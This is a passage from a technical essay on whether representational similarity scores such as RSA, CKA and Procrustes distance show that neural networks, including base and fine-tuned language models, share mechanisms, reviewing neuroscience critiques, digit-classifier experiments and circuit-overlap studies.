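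Repeating the training with another seed would help interpret nearly all of these results, and the Procrustes angle makes the runs easy to compare. Suppose two runs each end up 10 degrees from the base model. If they are about 14 degrees from each other, they moved in roughly perpendicular directions and have little change in common. If they are only 2 degrees apart, nearly all of the change is systematic, and it is worth testing whether the reward caused it.

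## Does similar geometry mean the same mechanism?

Two networks can arrange a set of inputs in nearly the same way and still process them differently, so even a perfectly accurate similarity score can't show that they share a mechanism. A network's mechanism is the features it extracts from an input and the units and connections that turn those features into an output. Neuroscientists have argued about this problem because they use RSA and CKA to compare brains with computer models. Their criticisms also apply, though less strongly, to tuned language models, because a tuned model starts with the base model's mechanism.

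### Testing the scores on a known network

The Brain-Score benchmark ranks artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that networks with very different designs get almost the same scores. For the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognizing objects, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016. Either the designs are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores don't reflect which ones are better.

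To find out, the researchers replaced the brain with a target they understood, an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They scored six candidate networks against the target and checked whether the one with the same architecture ranked first. In nearly every case, that candidate had different random starting weights from the target.

One score used linear regression to predict each of the target's units from a candidate's units. The correct architecture scored highest at most layers. However, CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed information back, was sometimes the best predictor of ResNet18, which passes information only forwards. A neuroscientist who got that result from a brain area might wrongly conclude that the area relies on recurrence.

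CKA did better, ranking the right architecture first for every target, though some other architectures scored nearly as high. It was less reliable at telling whether a network uses convolution (sliding small filters across an image) or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, this time leaving out the target's exact architecture. The two families' CKA scores didn't differ significantly at seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target.

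The right architecture was also easier to identify with realistic images than with textures and noise. Sample size may explain part of this difference. There were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, and uncorrected CKA tends to be high for all networks when there are few inputs.

These conditions were favourable, since there was no measurement noise and the candidates in the first test included the right architecture. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran a similar test with simulated behaviour instead of neural activity. Even with millions of simulated judgements, its procedure correctly identified which model had generated the data less than 80% of the time.

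### Matches that come from the images

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) produced high RSA scores between networks that relied on entirely different features. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs, but added to each a single pixel whose position revealed the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel, and it classified photographs almost perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it.

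The researchers had chosen the pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. If the first network represented cats and dogs similarly, for example, the cat and dog pixels were close together. On photographs with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two networks trained normally. The score was much lower when the positions didn't follow the first network's geometry, or when the researchers removed the pixels.

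The researchers found similar matches with brains. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. The pixel network also matched human recordings as well as a normally trained one, even though the researchers hadn't copied the brain's geometry. They had only placed the pixels for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate categories, with faces and bodies grouped within that arrangement.

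These experiments show that confounds can produce a match, but not that they produced the matches in earlier studies. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that showing that they did would require finding the actual confounds. They argue that such confounds are likely, because related categories tend to resemble one another in many ways, including shape, colour and texture. In a follow-up, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that change the images to remove the confounds.

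Some philosophers would reject the criticism because they hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same geometry represent the inputs alike, even if they use different features. But the similarity can still disappear when the inputs change, as it did when the researchers removed the pixels, so it may not predict how a tuned model will behave on new text.

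### How units divide the work

Two networks can also detect the same features but divide the work among their units differently. Suppose each of two networks has four units that respond to images of a 3 and an 8:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, image of a 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, image of an 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B, image of a 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
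| Network B, image of an 8 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

The distance between the two images is 2 in both networks, and their inner products are also the same, so no score computed from distances or inner products can distinguish the networks. But each unit in network A responds to only one digit, while two of the units in network B respond to both. Setting units 3 and 4 to zero would erase network A's response to the 8 without affecting its response to the 3, but would change both responses in network B.

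We can treat each row of the table as a point representing an image, whose coordinates are the units' responses to that image. Neuroscientists call the shape these points form a decoding manifold, because it shows how easily the image can be read out from the responses. We can also treat each column as a point representing a unit, whose coordinates are that unit's responses to the images. These points form an encoding manifold. They fall into two tight clusters in network A and are spread out in network B.

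*Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* introduced encoding manifolds to study how individual neurons contribute to vision. Neurons in the mouse retina form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while those in the visual cortex form a continuum. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) also found a continuum in five higher visual areas.

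### Reorganizing a digit classifier

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed the encoding manifold deliberately and measured what happened to the similarity scores. They trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits and studied a layer of 800 units. Some of the networks had an extra term in their training loss that grouped units by the digit they preferred, meaning the one that activated them most on average. For each unit $i$ and each other unit $p$ that prefers the same digit, this term uses the ratio

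$$q_{ip}=\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ lists unit $i$'s responses to a batch of images, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. The extra loss is $-\log q_{ip}$, averaged first over the units that share unit $i$'s preference and then over every unit that has at least one such partner. The loss falls when units that prefer the same digit respond alike and units that prefer different digits respond differently. The researchers multiplied this term by a weight $\lambda$ and trained 20 networks with $\lambda=0$ and 20 with $\lambda=10$.

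| Similarity to baseline networks | Baseline ($\lambda=0$) | Clustered ($\lambda=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Unit-level similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The unit-level score is based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the units of one network to those of another so that the distances between units agree as closely as possible. This score is 1 if the two encoding manifolds have the same shape.

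The clustered networks also worked somewhat differently. Bertram and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's score for each digit and used entropy to measure how evenly the contributions were spread. The average entropy fell from 5.919 to 5.756, which is like going from about 372 equally contributing units to about 316. This change is much smaller than the unit-level score suggests, and it follows almost directly from a loss that makes units specialize.

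The evidence for different behaviour is weaker. On heavily blurred images, the clustered networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the baseline networks 31.8%. This difference was significant overall, but not at any individual blur level. The clustered networks were also slightly less accurate on normal images (98.3% versus 98.6%). The researchers acknowledge that the extra loss changed both how selective the units were and how they were connected, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of clustering.

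Nor did the geometry stay exactly the same. In another comparison, the researchers varied $\lambda$ and scored each network against a baseline network:

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| Unit-level similarity | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.706 | 0.466 | 0.284 |

Two baseline networks with different seeds have a CKA of only 0.976, so the networks in this second comparison probably shared their starting weights. The reorganization changed the geometry, but at $\lambda=10$ it did so by no more than a new random seed would. The distinction matters for tuned models because researchers compare a tuned model with its own starting point rather than with a network trained from another seed.

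Recordings from animals also show that a high CKA score is weak evidence of how a population divides work among its neurons. Bertram and colleagues took samples of about 100 neurons from 1,139 in the mouse retina and used CKA to compare each sample with the full population. The score was 0.97 for samples spread across the encoding manifold and 0.98 for samples drawn from ten tight groups.

### What CKA implies about readouts

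Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a more positive account of the same scores. Suppose we want to predict a property of each input, such as its reward, as a weighted sum of the units. Let $z$ list the property for all $M$ inputs. One way to choose the weights $w$ is to maximize the agreement between $z$ and the prediction $Xw$, with a penalty for large weights:

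$$\frac1M z^\top Xw-\frac b2\|w\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w^*=\frac{1}{Mb}X^\top z .$$

The prediction $Xw^*$ is then proportional to $XX^\top z$. For a second network, it is proportional to $YY^\top z$, and the inner product of the two predictions is proportional to

$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z .$$

Averaging this over random properties whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance gives $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the networks' agreement with themselves gives CKA. A high CKA therefore means that linear readouts from the two networks make similar predictions on average across these properties.

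This average gives the most weight to the properties that vary most in the hidden states, which is why CKA barely fell when tuning tripled the quality axis in the earlier example. If reward is encoded along a low-variance direction, CKA can stay near 1 however the readout of reward changes.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing networks on one chosen property could be useful for testing a specific hypothesis. To test the reward hypothesis, we could compute $z^\top XX^\top z$, where $z$ is the vector of centered rewards, scaled to unit norm. In the example, this value is 4 before tuning and 36 afterwards, matching the reward coefficients from the regression. Length and other confounds can still distort this measure, just as they can distort a correlation between distances and rewards.

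*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also focuses on one task. It trains a readout for each system and correlates the readouts' decisions image by image. We could similarly train one readout on the base model's hidden states and another on the tuned model's to separate good answers from bad ones, then check whether both misclassify the same answers.

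Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that when the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized representations is small, the average difference between their readouts is also small. But when the average readout difference is small, the Procrustes distance may still be large if the representations differ along many directions.

The critics accept much of this. Bertram and colleagues agree that the scores are informative about how well one can read out a population's responses to a given set of inputs. They also note that the inventors of the scores never meant them to show that two networks have the same circuits. Dujmović and colleagues object to the conclusions researchers draw from RSA, not to RSA itself.

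### When one network descends from the other

Comparing a tuned model with its base model avoids some of these problems. Both have the same known architecture, so there is no need to infer it from the scores. Their units also correspond, because training started from the base model's weights.

A high similarity score is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when one network was tuned from the other. Two independently trained networks may produce similar geometries through different mechanisms. A tuned model starts with the base model's mechanism, so tuning would have to replace it with another that arranges the same inputs in nearly the same way. This is possible but seems unlikely after light tuning. In the digit experiment, every clustered network with a CKA of 0.998 also had a unit-level similarity of at least 0.94. This is weak evidence that the RLVR models with equally high CKA kept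 their base models' mechanisms, since a small digit classifier is a poor guide to a language model.

Because the starting and tuned models share units, we can also compare each unit with itself instead of searching for the best match between units, as the Gromov–Wasserstein distance does. Chan and colleagues did this, and also trained linear probes on the starting model and applied them unchanged to the tuned one. The probes transferred well after RLVR but less well after SFT. RLVR therefore preserved much of the same readout in the same coordinates, which CKA can't show because it ignores rotation.

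A unit-by-unit match is neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to share a mechanism. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weights without changing its outputs, so a model's units can stop matching the original ones even when it computes the same function. This is less of a problem for units inside an MLP block, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating them would generally change the result.

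Similar hidden states can also have different effects. For example, adding the same vector to every hidden state at a layer preserves the distances between them but can still turn off MLP units, such as those that promote toxic text in GPT-2. Tuning could also leave a layer's hidden states unchanged and alter only how later layers use them.

The fact that a tuned model starts from the base model doesn't remove confounds in the texts either. Suppose a base model distinguishes answers by their content and tuning makes it rely on their length. If the test answers with similar content also have similar lengths, the geometry could look much the same before and after tuning. Researchers would need answers whose content and length vary independently, just as the pixel experiments needed photographs without the pixels.

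### Checking the circuits

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how SFT and reinforcement learning affect a model's circuit, the set of components it uses for a task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for the attention heads it used to answer chemistry questions. For reinforcement learning, they used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

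Their search is a trained form of activation patching. For each question, they wrote an altered version, for example with the answer labels swapped. They ran the model on both versions and mixed the activations of each head $h$:

$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

They then adjusted the masks $m_h$ to make the altered version's answer more likely while replacing as few heads as possible. By the end, each mask was close to 0 or 1, and the heads with masks near 1 made up the circuit.

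| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of base circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 of 576 | – | – |
| SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The chance column follows from the circuit sizes and isn't reported in the paper. A random choice of 265 of the 576 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average. The SFT circuit's overlap with the base circuit is only slightly above chance, while the reinforcement-learning circuit's overlap is 17 percentage points above it.

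Some of the apparent loss may come from variation between searches. If two searches on the unchanged base model agreed on only 75% of the heads, a 68% overlap would indicate little change. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how closely repeated searches on the base model agree. Their circuits also contain about half of all the heads, which narrows down the mechanism very little. Their analysis leaves out the MLP blocks.

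It is also unclear which model reinforcement learning started from. The methods section describes it as continuing from the SFT model, but in the plot of circuit overlap during training, both methods start at 100%. If reinforcement learning did start from the SFT model, its higher overlap would mean that it brought back heads that SFT had dropped. The researchers suggest that something like this happened, since the overlap rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second passes through the data, but a change that small could also be noise.

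The circuit study supports the geometric evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model than SFT does. *RL's Razor* reached the same conclusion from CKNNA scores, starting with the same Qwen model. But the two studies' findings about outputs conflict. In the circuit study, the reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL divergence from the base model than the SFT model did, yet it forgot less. Extra training after SFT could explain the larger divergence.

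Neither study measured both geometry and circuits, so we don't know whether models with similar geometry also keep similar circuits. Researchers could test this by measuring CKA, unit-by-unit correlation and circuit overlap at many checkpoints from the same training runs. If CKA predicted circuit overlap among checkpoints trained by the same method, researchers could use it instead of the circuit search and save compute.

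### What follows from each result

High similarity between a base model and its tuned version means linear readouts of the properties that dominate the geometry behave similarly in both models on the texts tested. Combined with high unit-by-unit correlations and probes that transfer between the models, it is good evidence that light tuning left most of the mechanism in place. But something in the model must have changed to alter its behaviour, and this evidence can't rule out that the tuned model uses a weak direction in a new way.

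A low similarity score shows that the dominant geometry changed on the texts tested, unless chance, noise or extreme values explain the score, but the old mechanism may still be there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient, but not necessary, for two networks to support similar functions. Harvey and colleagues cite recurrent networks that solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometries. The low CKA after DPO on mathematics solutions is consistent with these findings, since the model could still solve grade-school problems.

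When an RDM correlates with reward, the distances may follow reward itself or something else that varies with it among the answers tested. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and are 100, 200, 300 and 400 words long, and a model's hidden states represent only length. The distances between the hidden states then correlate perfectly with the differences in reward. If the answers were instead 300, 100, 400 and 200 words long, the correlation would be −0.8 with the same model.

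Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing a network's RDM with one built from a clear hypothesis, and a table of reward differences can serve as one. This comparison works best when a program checks the answers, because researchers then know exactly what earns the reward. A learned reward model is itself a complex network, and its scores may depend on length or tone in ways nobody has identified. Regression can adjust only for the confounds that researchers measure. For a stronger test, researchers could edit the answers so that the reward changes but length and style stay the same, then patch the resulting change in hidden states into another run to see whether the model's choices change too.
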